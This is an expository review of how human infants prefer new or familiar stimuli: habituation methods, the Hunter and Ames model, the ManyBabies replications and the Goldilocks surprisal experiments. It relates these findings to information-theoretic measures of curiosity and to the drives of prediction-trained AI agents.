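# What infant novelty preferences imply about the drives of prediction-trained agents

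## The question and the concepts it needs

Novelty preference is the tendency to look longer at something new than at something already seen, or to choose it more often. Familiarity preference is the reverse. Developmental psychologists have recorded both in human infants, who cannot answer questions but can control where they look. Much of their evidence comes from habituation, the decline in looking as a stimulus repeats, and dishabituation, the recovery of looking when a different stimulus appears.

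Infants also learn by prediction. They pick up the statistics of what they see and hear, and they react when an object seems to break the laws of physics. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) treat these abilities and the self-supervised training of language and video models as two forms of learning from observation. They add that even newborns steer their own input by turning towards faces and speech. Infants are the best-studied learners that both predict the world and select which part of it to predict next. Their artificial counterpart is a prediction-trained agent, which is a system that gets its knowledge largely from learning to predict its inputs and can also choose actions. A language model that searches the web is one example.

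Skill at prediction does not settle what such a system will do when it can choose between the new and the familiar. New things leave more to learn; familiar things produce fewer errors. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, write both tendencies in one notation. Let E(t) be the distance between what a predictor forecast and what then happened, and let C be a constant. A novelty-seeking robot gets the reward

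r = C · E(t)

and a familiarity-seeking robot gets

r = C / E(t).

Both rewards use the same predictor. Oudeyer and Kaplan accept the second as an intrinsic motivation, although it typically will not push an organism to explore. Infants sometimes follow neither rule. *The Goldilocks Effect* reports that they are most likely to keep attending to events of intermediate predictability.

We also can't infer a machine's drives directly from an infant's. Dupoux and colleagues propose that evolution hardwired the rules by which an infant shifts between looking, acting and learning. If so, an infant's preference for novelty may come as much from those inherited rules as from prediction, and an artificial predictor has that preference only if its designers or training put it there.

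### Five quantities

"New", "surprising" and "interesting" cover several quantities that don't always rise and fall together. Surprisal, information gain, expected information gain and learning progress all depend on what a particular learner already expects, so the same event can score high for one learner and zero for another. Irreducible noise is a property of the source and is the same for every learner.

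**Surprisal** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ p(x).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. If the forecast gave rain a one-in-eight chance, rain carries 3 bits. An event the learner was certain would happen carries 0 bits.

**Information gain** is the size of the change in the learner's beliefs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the beliefs after the observation, q, and the beliefs before it, p:

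D(q‖p) = Σ q(i) · log₂ [q(i) / p(i)].

Suppose a set of keys is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. Finding them in the kitchen raises the probability that they are there from 25% to 100%, a gain of 2 bits of information. If they aren't in the kitchen, the probability for each of the other three rooms rises to a third, a gain of about 0.42 bits.

**Expected information gain** is the same quantity computed before looking. The learner takes each possible outcome of an action a, works out how far that outcome would change its beliefs, and averages by probability:

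EIG(a) = Σ p(x | a) · D(beliefs after x ‖ beliefs now).

Checking the kitchen has an expected gain of ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.42, or about 0.81 bits. Asking a flatmate which floor the keys are on, with two rooms to a floor, has an expected gain of exactly 1 bit, so someone who wants information should ask first. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, warn that the literature often confuses this calculation with a similar one, in which the agent acts, sees the outcome and then scores the change. The difference matters when judging an agent, because only the calculation made in advance requires the agent to anticipate what it would learn.

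**Learning progress** is the rate at which predictions improve. One version compares the error on an event before the learner updates, E(t), with the error the updated learner would make on that same event, E′(t):

LP = E(t) − E′(t).

Another version compares average error some time ago with average error now. A person getting used to an unfamiliar accent makes fast progress in the first hour and almost none after a month. The errors compared have to come from the same kind of situation. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a robot that turns from a leaf blowing in the wind to a blank white wall. Its errors drop sharply, so a formula that compared errors across the two scenes would reward it for learning when it has learned nothing. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) equates interest with the steepness of the learning curve, which makes an agent bored by both what it can already predict and what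 it apparently never will.

**Irreducible noise** is the unpredictability that remains when the learner knows everything there is to know about the source. If θ stands for the true workings of the source, the noise is the entropy

H(x | θ) = −Σ p(x | θ) · log₂ p(x | θ).

de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, give the pattern of raindrops on the ground as an example: always surprising, and never any easier to predict.

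A simple identity connects these quantities. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner, a statistical model that updates its expectations optimally from the events so far,

expected surprisal = expected information gain + irreducible noise.

An agent that seeks surprisal therefore seeks both information and noise, and only the information runs out. This causes the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error tends to stay with a source of pure noise, such as a screen of static.

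A small example shows how far the numbers can diverge. An object can reappear in any of four places, and the learner starts by assigning a 25% probability to each. In de Boer and colleagues' illustration, one appearance in the top left corner raises that corner to 40% and lowers each of the others to 20%. These figures follow from the counting rule in *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, where the learner begins as if it had already seen the object once in each place. We can compare this first appearance with one that follows a thousand evenly spread appearances, assuming the object in fact moves purely at random.

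| Quantity, in bits | First appearance | After 1,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Learning progress on the event just seen | 0.68 | 0.004 |
| Information gain about where the object will appear next | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| Information gain about the underlying odds | 0.44 | 0.002 |

Surprisal stays constant, while every measure of learning drops sharply. The table has two rows for information gain because studies define it in two ways. The infant studies compare successive forecasts of the next location, while Elmoznino and colleagues compare successive beliefs about θ, here the hidden odds. Their identity holds only under the second definition. It divides the 2 bits of surprisal at the first appearance into 0.44 bits of information and 1.56 bits of noise, averaged over all the odds the learner still considers possible. A claim that infants and machines both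 follow "information gain" may therefore refer to two different quantities.

### Three kinds of system

L(θ, a) is the prediction error of a model with parameters θ on the data collected through actions a. All three kinds of system adjust θ to reduce L. They differ in who or what determines a, and for what purpose.

Engineers choose the training data for a passive predictor, and training finds the θ with the lowest average error on that data. Dupoux and colleagues point out that such systems have no built-in mechanism for deciding what data to acquire next. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a passive predictor prefers novelty, since it makes no choices that could show a preference.

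An error-reducing agent also chooses its actions to make L smaller. It can do this by learning about its surroundings or by going somewhere easy to predict. The second option leads to the dark-room problem, the objection that such an agent should seek out an empty, perfectly predictable place.

A curiosity-rewarded agent has a predictor that lowers L and a separate action selector with a different objective, based on the predictor's errors. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) reviews designs in which one module learns to predict the consequences of the robot's actions and another learns to predict the first module's errors. Some of these robots take the action with the largest expected error. Others take the action expected to reduce error the most, and so leave noise alone. Both signals are intrinsic rewards, meaning they are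 computed from the learner's own predictions or experience and not from success at an outside task. In the error-seeking version, the predictor keeps removing the errors that the selector is rewarded for finding, so the agent's interest in anything learnable fades with exposure, much as an infant's looking does in habituation.

These systems are easy to confuse because the phrase "trained on prediction" fits all of them. It describes how θ was produced but does not specify a. Present-day language-model agents complicate this further because they are trained in stages. Dupoux and colleagues describe a massive phase of next-token prediction, followed by a disconnected phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first phase produces a passive predictor. Any preference the finished agent has between new and familiar things could come from the human choices recorded in its training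 text, from the later rewards or from its instructions, and the word "prediction" does not identify the source.

Researchers also disagree about whether such an agent learns while it works. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, stress that its weights stay fixed, so new observations change the input to the predictive function but not the function itself. Elmoznino and colleagues treat a sequence model with frozen weights as an implicit Bayesian learner, because its predictions sharpen as its context fills. The second view is more useful for measuring information gain or learning progress, since both depend on how predictions change, whether the weights or the context changed. Amayuelas and colleagues do have a point about persistence, though, because an improvement that exists only in the context is lost when the context is.

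### Behaviour, drive and goal

"The agent explores" can be a claim about behaviour, meaning that the agent visits new places, opens unfamiliar files or tries untested options more often than some baseline. Random action selection can produce this behaviour. Amayuelas and colleagues describe two agents that investigate a new material. One generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other keeps competing hypotheses, predicts the result of each candidate experiment under each hypothesis, and runs the most informative experiment. An observer who counted experiments might not be able to tell the two agents apart. For this reason, Amayuelas and colleagues call their category of curious agents "computational, not behavioral".

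A drive is something in an agent that makes exploring attractive enough that the agent will give up something else to do it. An intrinsic reward can create a drive. In *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) adopt a deliberately rough definition of curiosity as "a drive state for information", comparable to wanting food or water. They leave open whether its origin is internal or external, conscious or unconscious.

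An agent has exploration as a goal when it represents finding things out as an outcome and picks plans because they lead to that outcome. It should be able to find another plan when its usual one is blocked. A drive can operate without such planning. For example, a robot may turn towards flickering lights merely because that movement was rewarded in the past. An agent can also have a goal without a drive, as when a user tells it to survey every folder on a disk and it methodically does so.

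A goal or drive to explore can also be instrumental, meaning that it serves another end, or terminal, meaning that the agent values exploration for itself. *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* illustrates a similar contrast with a Twitter feed that contains news of an accident on the reader's route to work, which can change the route, and news of a celebrity's love life, which changes nothing the reader will do. The two motives often mix, as when a pupil works at mathematics for both the grade and the pleasure. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, regard such mixtures as common outside the laboratory.

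Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal" motivation with the example of a child who does homework because he believes it will get him the job he dreams of. His motivation is internal because it comes from him, but extrinsic because the homework serves a separate outcome. Similarly, an intrinsic reward in training does not imply a terminal goal in the trained agent. Designers choose the reward signal, often to help the agent succeed at some outside task, and what the agent ends up pursuing has to be established separately.

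Observation alone often can't show why an agent seeks information. Kidd and Hayden consider a monkey that performs a colour task for the chance to look around. The monkey may want the view itself, it may suppose that the view holds something it can use, or natural selection may have favoured seeking information in most circumstances. Preverbal infants pose the same difficulty. Artificial agents can at least produce reports of their reasons, and researchers can in principle inspect their training objectives.

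### The order of work

Someone who has to judge a particular agent therefore has six jobs. Each depends on the ones before it.

1. Measure the preference. Establish whether the learner really looks at or chooses the new thing more, and after how much exposure to the old one.
2. Score the stimuli. Replace "new" and "complex" with numbers from an explicit model of what the learner expects.
3. Identify the quantity that drives attention. Surprising events are often informative as well, so this takes cases in which the two come apart.
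4. Derive what the training objective rewards. The same predictor can sit inside a system that gains from novelty, loses by it or gets nothing either way.
5. Test the agent, on cases where the candidate objectives call for different choices: a source of pure noise, a pattern it can learn and a pattern it already knows.
6. Interpret the result, by asking whether the exploration needs a drive or a goal to explain it, and whether it would continue if it stopped being useful for anything else.

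## Measuring whether infants prefer the new or the familiar

Researchers measure whether infants prefer the new or the familiar by timing how long they look at each. Robert Fantz established this method in 1964 by repeatedly showing infants two pictures at once, one that stayed the same and one that changed. The share of their looking time that went to the unchanging picture gradually fell. *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* cites evidence that even newborns lose interest in a repeated image and turn to a new one.

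Most of the researchers who followed Fantz used novelty preference as a test of memory. An infant that looks longer at a new face must have noticed that it differs from the old one, and so must remember something of the old one. To get a clear result, researchers repeated the old face until the infant was tired of it. Many of the field's novelty preferences therefore come from procedures that researchers chose because they produce novelty preferences. Such results are a poor guide to what infants prefer after a glance or two.

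### The procedures

In habituation to a criterion, the researcher shows an infant one picture repeatedly until looking time falls to some fraction of its starting level, often half. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for a set time. Suppose an infant looks for 16 seconds on the first trial and 12 on the second. The average is 14 seconds, so the criterion is 7. The next four looks last 13, 9, 6 and 5 seconds. The average of the latest two looks first drops below 7 after the sixth trial, when it is 5.5 seconds, and the researcher then shows a new picture. If the infant looks at it for 12 seconds, looking has dishabituated, or recovered, by 6.5 seconds. *The Novelty Effect as a Predictor of Language Outcome* reports similar figures for 32 infants, who looked for an average of 5.45 seconds on each of the last two habituation trials and 12.72 seconds on each of the two test trials, which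 tested whether they recognised a new face.

This procedure gives slow and fast infants as much exposure as each needs. But looking times vary from trial to trial, so a rule that stops after two short looks will sometimes stop when both were short by chance. The next look would then probably be longer even if the picture had not changed. One remedy is a control group. *Newborn Habituation to Visual Stimuli* (1974) habituated 36 newborns to a checkerboard, then showed some of them the same board again and others a different one. Another remedy is to show every infant both old and new items at test, as *Infants learn better from left to right* did with sequences that followed a rule. Those infants took about eight trials to habituate. At test they looked for 7.86 seconds at sequences with a new rule and 5.67 seconds at sequences with the old one. Chance recovery cannot explain this difference,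 because it would lengthen looks at both.

In fixed familiarisation, every infant gets the same amount of exposure. Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023), in *ManyBabies 5*, distinguish showing a picture for, say, 10 seconds from showing it until the infant has looked at it for 10 seconds. Fixing the time on the screen is easy and keeps the delay before the test constant, but an infant who looked for 4 of the 10 seconds has seen far less than one who looked throughout. Fixing the looking time removes that difference, but it requires an eye tracker or a trained observer who can judge the infant's gaze live, and it makes the session longer for restless infants. With either method, the experimenter doesn't check that looking declined before the test. *Habituation, Adaptation and Prediction Processes in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* points out that a novelty preference after fixed familiarisation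 therefore may or may not reflect habituation.

The test trial can also take two forms. In a paired comparison, the old and new pictures appear side by side, and the score is

novelty score = time on new / (time on new + time on old).

A score of 50% means no preference. Researchers usually swap the positions of the two pictures halfway through, in case the infant favours the left or the right. A sleepy infant looks less at both pictures, so the score partly corrects for mood. But it doesn't show how long the infant looked in total. A score of 60% could come from 12 seconds on the new picture and 8 on the old, or from 3 seconds and 2. An infant may also look back at the old picture to compare it with the new one, and that counts as time on the old picture.

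The alternative is to show one picture per test trial and time how long the infant looks at each. That time depends on how alert the infant is and on the rule for deciding when a look has ended. An infant may also look for a long time because it is searching for a difference, because it is enjoying the picture, or with no discernible interest.

### The Hunter and Ames model

Some studies found that infants looked longer at the old picture. Hunter and Ames offered an explanation in 1988, and Kosie and colleagues call their model the most influential account of looking preferences in infancy research. An infant who has taken in only part of a picture goes back to it to finish the job, and so shows a familiarity preference. Once the infant has taken in the whole picture, a different one offers more to learn, and the preference switches to novelty. Three things set the pace:

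- More exposure moves the infant from preferring the familiar to preferring the new.
- Older infants make the switch sooner.
- Harder tasks, such as more complex pictures, delay it.

The model is verbal, but a rough formula helps to show both its appeal and its trouble. Let t be exposure time, s the infant's processing speed, which rises with age, and c the complexity of the picture. The infant's progress through the picture is then something like

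u = t · s / c.

When u is close to zero, the infant has no preference. As u grows, it comes to prefer the familiar picture, and past some threshold u* it prefers the new one.

A researcher knows t but has no agreed way to measure s, c or u*, so after the experiment there is almost always a value of u that fits the result. A preference for the new item would mean that infants had finished encoding the old one, while a preference for the old one would mean they had not. No preference would mean that they had not begun to learn or were in the middle of the switch. *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty Responses to Words* notes that the model includes a long, stable period of no preference before any learning, and that the pace of the switch probably varies from infant to infant. The model could therefore also fit the results of *Untangling brain and behavioural measures of visual statistical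 learning*, where infants showed no reliable preference between new and familiar pairs of images at any of three ages.

*No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts* (Raz, Cao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a 2009 study of rule learning by Johnson and colleagues. The study found a novelty preference in 8-month-olds in one condition, familiarity preferences in 11-month-olds in three others, and no significant preference in four more. Based on age alone, we would expect the older infants to be closer to a novelty preference. Johnson and colleagues explained the pattern afterwards by combining two factors, harder rules and faster encoding in older children. They may be right, but the same two factors could also have explained the opposite pattern.

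Under the model, more exposure to the same picture can turn an infant's familiarity preference into a novelty preference, but never the reverse. To test this, a researcher has to vary the exposure and hold everything else fixed.

### Varying the exposure

*Effects of Attention on Infants' Preference for Briefly Exposed Visual Stimuli* (Richards, 1997) summarises several older studies that did this and found the switch. Rose and colleagues (1982) showed solid objects to infants aged 3 to 6 months for 5 to 30 seconds. After 5 or 10 seconds, the infants preferred the familiar object. The 6-month-olds preferred the new one after 15 seconds, and the 3-month-olds after 30 seconds. Wagner and Sakovits (1986) reported novelty scores of 46% after 10 seconds and 56% after 60 seconds in 9-month-olds looking at simple shapes. Hunter and colleagues (1982, 1983) interrupted some infants before they had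 habituated to a display of objects. At test, those infants spent more time on the familiar objects, while fully habituated infants mostly examined the new ones.

Richards then ran the experiment with computer-generated patterns and paired comparisons on 15 infants, five at each of three ages. Each infant went through every exposure time. The table gives their average novelty scores.

| Age | 2.5 s | 5 s | 7.5 s | 10 s | 20 s |
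|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 weeks | 53% | 53% | 44% | 61% | 46% |
| 20 weeks | 54% | 37% | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| 26 weeks | 32% | 24% | 60% | 57% | 71% |
| All infants | 47% | 39% | 48% | 58% | 58% |

The bottom row and the row for 26-week-olds are close to what Hunter and Ames predict. The youngest infants fit badly, since their score fluctuates around 50% and ends below it. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the familiarity preference appears only in one age group at one exposure time, a group of five babies, and in the pooled average that includes them.

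A second experiment, with 60 infants, better supports the idea of partial encoding. Richards played a *Sesame Street* film until the infant's heart rate slowed, a sign of sustained attention, and then replaced the film with a pattern for 2.5 or 5 seconds. In infants of 20 and 26 weeks, seeing the pattern for 5 seconds during sustained attention led to a novelty preference similar to the one after 20 seconds of ordinary exposure. How much an infant takes in evidently depends on its state as well as on exposure time, so studies that measure exposure only in seconds may misjudge how much infants have encoded.

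Raz and colleagues tested this more directly, also varying exposure within each child. In their first experiment, 64 children aged 3 to 5 watched animated creatures and pressed a key whenever they wanted to move on to the next one. Each child saw eight blocks of six trials. The same creature usually repeated throughout a block, but in some blocks a different one appeared on the second, fourth or sixth trial. Children looked for less time as a creature repeated, and they looked longer at a new creature than at the old one even on the second trial, after a single exposure.

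The second experiment tested 66 infants aged 7 to 10 months at home over Zoom, and the analysis included 60 of them. One group saw an animated animal 0, 4 or 8 times before the test, and the other group saw it 1, 3 or 9 times. The test trial then showed either the same animal or a new one, alone on the screen, until the infant looked away. Each infant completed up to six blocks, with each number of exposures followed once by the same animal and once by a new one.

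After 8 or 9 exposures, the infants looked roughly twice as long at a new animal as at the old one. After 1, 3 or 4 exposures, they showed no significant preference. As exposure increased, they looked less at the old animal, and their novelty preference grew steadily, with no early shift towards the familiar. Raz and colleagues conclude that limited exposure doesn't generally produce familiarity preferences. Their result fits RANCH, a model in which infants look to gain information, and which never predicts a familiarity preference.

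The new experiment makes a large familiarity preference unlikely under its conditions, but a small one remains possible. Each exposure showed the moving animal for 3 seconds, so the short conditions totaled 3 to 12 seconds, the range in which the older studies found familiarity preferences. The infants were also about the same age as those in Wagner and Sakovits's study. But familiarity preferences at that age, if they exist, may be small. With its margin of error, the combined estimate for the short exposures runs from about 14% less looking at the new animal than at the familiar one to about 37% more. Wagner and Sakovits's score of 46% corresponds to 15% less, almost exactly at the edge of that range.

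Experimental conditions may also affect which preference infants show. Raz and colleagues showed one animal at a time, whereas many of the studies that found familiarity preferences used pairs. They suggest that a preference for the familiar might appear only when an infant can pick it out from an alternative, or when a brief exposure makes the infant like a picture. The materials also matter a great deal. In two earlier pilot studies by the same group, infants who saw the preschoolers' creatures showed no replicable habituation and no replicable preference for the new or the familiar.

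Whether infants prefer the new or the familiar probably depends most on the task. Raz and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of how infants find words in speech. Bergmann and Cristia (2016) covered words in the infants' native language and found a preference for the familiar throughout the first year. Black and Bergmann (2017) covered learning new words from the statistics of syllables and found a preference for the new from 4 to 11 months. Neither found the switch with age that Hunter and Ames would suggest. There is some evidence for the age rule in vision. *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors* describes an experiment at 5, 7 and 12 months in which older infants needed fewer trials before they chose the new picture three times in a row, and infants born preterm needed more. But any theory in which older infants learn faster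 would also predict that they move to the new picture sooner.

### ManyBabies 5

A large, direct test of Hunter and Ames's model is still under way. It is the fifth project of ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories on six continents that run the same experiment together. Kosie and colleagues plan to test at least 1,280 infants between 3 and 15 months old, in about 40 laboratories. The pictures are fractals and "fribbles", colourful computer-generated figures with a body and one or more appendages. Half of the pictures are simple and half are complex. In each trial, an infant sees one picture until they have looked at it for a total of 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The infant then sees that picture beside a new one in two 5-second tests, with the sides swapped between tests. Twelve such trials cover every combination of exposure, complexity and type of picture.

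Sample size matters because the effects could be small. Kosie and colleagues want to detect an effect of d = 0.2, a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation. In the face study described above, infants' novelty scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so an effect of that size would move the average from 50% to only 52.4%. Detecting such a shift four times out of five takes about 200 infants for a single comparison, and more to study age or complexity as well.

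The three main hypotheses are that novelty preference will be stronger after longer exposure, in older infants and for simpler pictures. All three could be confirmed even if no infant preferred the familiar picture. For example, a novelty score that rose from 52% after 5 seconds to 60% after 15 would confirm the prediction about exposure, and so would one that rose from 42% to 55%. Only the second pattern includes the early familiarity preference that distinguishes Hunter and Ames's model. The most informative result will therefore be the score after 5 seconds, especially for the youngest infants viewing the complex pictures.

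The revised plan for *ManyBabies 5* improves on an earlier version by adding equivalence tests, which can show that an effect is too small to matter. In the earlier version, a non-significant result would have counted neither for nor against the model. Under that earlier plan, data collection was due to finish in June 2024. Lancaster University's *ManyBabies 5* project page instead gives dates from May 2025 to August 2026, and the team does not appear to have published results as of early December 2026. A companion meta-analysis, meant to estimate how strong and how common both preferences are, was still at the stage of coding articles when MB5-Meta's *Project Overview* was written.

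### Unstable scores and null results

A preference can be real on average and still be a poor guide to an individual infant. *The stability of visual habituation during the first year of life* (Colombo, Mitchell and colleagues, 1987) measured habituation repeatedly in the same infants. Only the length of an infant's longest look was consistently stable across the ages tested. Whether an infant dishabituated, and by how much, was not consistently reliable. An infant whose looking recovers strongly one week may not show the same recovery the next, so one session is weak evidence that a particular baby is a novelty seeker. Low reliability also adds noise to comparisons between groups, and small samples cannot average that noise out.

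The average also varies with the method. ManyBabies 1 measured infants' preference for the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. The overall effect was d = 0.35, but it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 depending on how the laboratory measured looking.

Well-known findings can also fail to replicate in larger studies. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that 7-month-olds who had listened to syllables in one pattern, such as ABA, could tell new syllables in that pattern from new syllables in another, such as ABB. Dozens of later studies built on the result. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* repeated the experiment in four laboratories with the original recordings and 96 infants, and found no difference in looking. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories. They found no significant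 difference between sequences that followed the rule and sequences that broke it, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no difference. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning, but they averaged only 27 infants each, so these individual failures are weak evidence compared with the pooled result. *Brief Report*, which tested 86 of the project's infants at two points six months apart, also found no evidence of rule learning.

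Visser and colleagues found no overall preference across 31 samples, and no effect of age. A defender of Hunter and Ames could argue that some infants preferred the familiar pattern, others preferred the new one, and the two groups cancelled out. This is possible in one laboratory but much harder to believe across 31 samples, because older infants should have leaned towards novelty and younger ones towards familiarity. The null result does not show that infants are indifferent to novelty in general. If the infants never learned the rule, the sequences that broke it were not new to them in the relevant sense, and the experiment could not have measured a preference at all.

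### When the "familiar" object looks newer

The opposite error is to mislabel a real difference in looking time. To test whether infants can mentally rotate an object, some researchers habituate them to a video of a block figure turning through part of a circle. They then show either the same figure or its mirror image, turning through angles the infants haven't seen. In one study, infants looked longer at the mirror image when the test angles began almost where the habituation angles had ended, but longer at the original figure when there was a 54° gap. The researchers interpreted this as a switch from novelty preference to familiarity preference, as Hunter and Ames would predict for a harder task.

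In *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, Aubret and Triesch (2025) offer a simpler explanation. They trained a neural network on about 219,000 videos that show objects from changing viewpoints, roughly as a crawling child would see them. They then showed it the block figures and measured how closely each test video resembled the habituation video. The network could not perform mental rotation. For gaps of up to about 20°, the original figure was the closer match. For larger gaps, the mirror image was closer, because a figure seen from the far side can look more like its mirror image than like itself. Comparing raw pixels gave a similar trend.

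On this account, the infants always looked longer at whichever video was less like what they had seen. At the larger gap that happened to be the original figure, so their preference never switched. Aubret and Triesch's explanation works if infants compare a new view with the single closest one they remember, but it fails if they average over all the remembered views, because the network then showed no preference for the mirror image even at small gaps. Aubret and Triesch know of no experiment that shows which comparison young children make.

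## Scoring predictability and testing for a preference for the moderately predictable

Whether the block figure or its mirror image looked newer to those infants depends on how one measures newness. Hunter and Ames's model has a similar problem because it doesn't quantify a picture's complexity. Surprisal can provide a number, given a model of what the infant expected at each moment.

Psychologists had theories about a preferred level of novelty long before they had such a number. Sheldon (1969) traces the idea to conflicting research on animals, which mostly approached new things in laboratory studies but avoided them in many field studies. Several theorists reconciled these findings by proposing that an organism has an optimum level of novelty, though they disagreed on what to measure. Hunt wrote of incongruity, Dember and Walker of complexity, and Glanzer of the rate of information. Dember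 and Earl had already argued in 1957 for a preference for intermediate complexity, and Berlyne took a similar view of exploration in his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, in *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, summarise the version that Kinney and Kagan proposed for infants in 1976, in which attending to moderately new things keeps infants from wasting time on what they already know and helps them finish ideas they have partly built. All these theories were hard to test because researchers judged complexity by eye or worked it out from the looking times the theory was supposed to predict.

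### Turning a sequence into surprisal

In *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), the same three psychologists replaced those judgements with an ideal learner that does little more than count. Suppose that K different events are possible, that the learner has seen N events so far, and that event i was cᵢ of them. The learner's forecast is

p(next event is i) = (cᵢ + α) / (N + K·α).

The prior count α is 1 here, as it was for the object that could appear in four places. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet-multinomial model.

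Three boxes, A, B and C, each hide a toy that can pop up. The toys appear in the order A, A, A, B. The table shows the learner at each step of this sequence, then the learner's forecast for each possible fifth event.

| Event | Counts beforehand for A, B, C (prior included) | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 bits |
| Second: A | 2, 1, 1 | 2/4 | 1.00 bits |
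| Third: A | 3, 1, 1 | 3/5 | 0.74 bits |
| Fourth: B | 4, 1, 1 | 1/6 | 2.58 bits |
| Fifth, if A | 4, 2, 1 | 4/7 | 0.81 bits |
| Fifth, if B | 4, 2, 1 | 2/7 | 1.81 bits |
| Fifth, if C | 4, 2, 1 | 1/7 | 2.81 bits |

The prior count matters most for C. Without it, a toy that had never appeared would have zero probability and infinite surprisal.

This learner ignores order, so its forecast is the same after A A A B as after B A A A. A second version counts transitions, meaning how often one event has followed another. Their forecasts differ after a sequence like A B A B A B A B. The order-blind learner has counted four As and four Bs, so it gives A and B the same probability of coming next, 5/11 (1.14 bits). The transition-based learner uses only what has followed B, which was A all three times. With the same prior, it gives A a probability of 4/6 (0.58 bits) and B a probability of 1/6 (2.58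 bits).

### The 2012 experiments

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin showed sequences of this kind to 72 infants aged 7 and 8 months. In the first experiment, 42 infants watched a single patterned box open and close, which took two seconds each time. The first opening always revealed a toy. After that, the toy appeared with a probability fixed for that trial. Each infant saw 21 probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, twice each, with a new box and toy each time. In the second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes, each with its own toy, and one toy popped up every two seconds. The 32 sequences ranged from a single toy appearing repeatedly to mixtures of all three.

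Each trial ended when an eye tracker registered that the infant had looked away from the screen for more than one second, or after 60 seconds. Parents wore visors and listened to music through headphones so that they couldn't influence the infant. The experimenters also shuffled the toys, boxes and sequence order for each infant, which kept an especially attractive toy from producing the result.

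The analysis excluded trials that ran the full 60 seconds (2.4% in the first experiment and 5.4% in the second). It also excluded about a fifth of trials because the tracker lost the infant's eyes while the infant was still watching. Trials with fewer than four events were excluded too, since that would be too few for the infant to form an expectation.

Most looking-time studies compare average looking times. This one asked, for every event an infant saw, whether the infant looked away at that event. Ordinary regression doesn't suit such data, because an infant who has looked away contributes nothing more to the trial. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study survival, since a patient can die only once, and the team borrowed one of their methods, Cox regression. Leaving out the control variables, the model is

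h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x + β₂x²).

Here h(t) is the chance that an infant who is still watching looks away at event number t. The baseline h₀(t) is that chance before accounting for the event's surprisal, and x is surprisal, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If β₂ is positive, the curve bends upwards at both ends.

The baseline is needed because the range of possible surprisal scores widens during a trial. With three boxes and a prior count of one, the fifth event must score between 0.49 and 2.81 bits, while the twenty-first can score between 0.13 and 4.52 bits. Very low and very high scores therefore occur only late in a trial. If infants tended to keep watching for the first few events regardless of surprisal, a plot of looking away against surprisal would still show a U. The regression removes this effect by comparing events at the same position in the trial. The team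 also considered controls for the number of trials the infant had already seen, whether an event repeated the one before, and the uncertainty remaining in the ideal learner's estimate of the odds. For the three boxes, they added controls for whether a toy was appearing for the first time and how many toys had yet to appear.

In both experiments, the chance of looking away followed a U-shaped curve. In the first, infants were least likely to look away when an event had a surprisal of around 1.25 bits, meaning that the learner had given it a 42% chance. Each increase of one standard deviation in squared surprisal multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05. In the second experiment, the factor was 1.31 with the order-blind learner and 1.43 with the transition-based one. If an infant would otherwise have a 10% chance of looking away, these factors raise it to 10.5%, 13.1% and 14.3%.

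The first experiment is weak evidence by itself. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team kept the variables that improved the fit, which tends to make p-values too low. The regression also didn't account for differences between infants. The second experiment is much more convincing, with a p-value of 0.013 for the order-blind learner and about 0.00002 for the transition-based one.

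The second experiment also gives some reason to think that infants track order. The two learners' scores correlated at 0.62. When the team entered both into one regression, the transition-based score still predicted looking away, but the order-blind score did not. The team regards this as strong evidence that infants track transitions. It is more cautious about concluding that they don't track simple frequencies, because the scores overlap so much and infant data are so noisy.

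### Sounds, older children and monkeys

The auditory study used the same method with 34 infants of the same age. Each sequence used up to three different sounds, such as a door closing, a flute note or a train whistle. Every two seconds, one sound played while a box on the screen opened to reveal the same toy. Since the picture never changed within a trial, only the sounds could explain why infants looked away at one event and not another.

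The transition-based score again produced a U, with a factor of 1.15. The order-blind score also produced a U in the raw data, lowest at about 2 bits, but that U disappeared once the regression accounted for when infants usually looked away. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants may rely more on order when they listen than when they look, since sounds are gone as soon as they occur. They also acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect an order-blind effect. The rule about short trials removed far more data here, because infants stopped watching before the fourth event in 40.9% of trials. The pattern was similar when the team required only three events.

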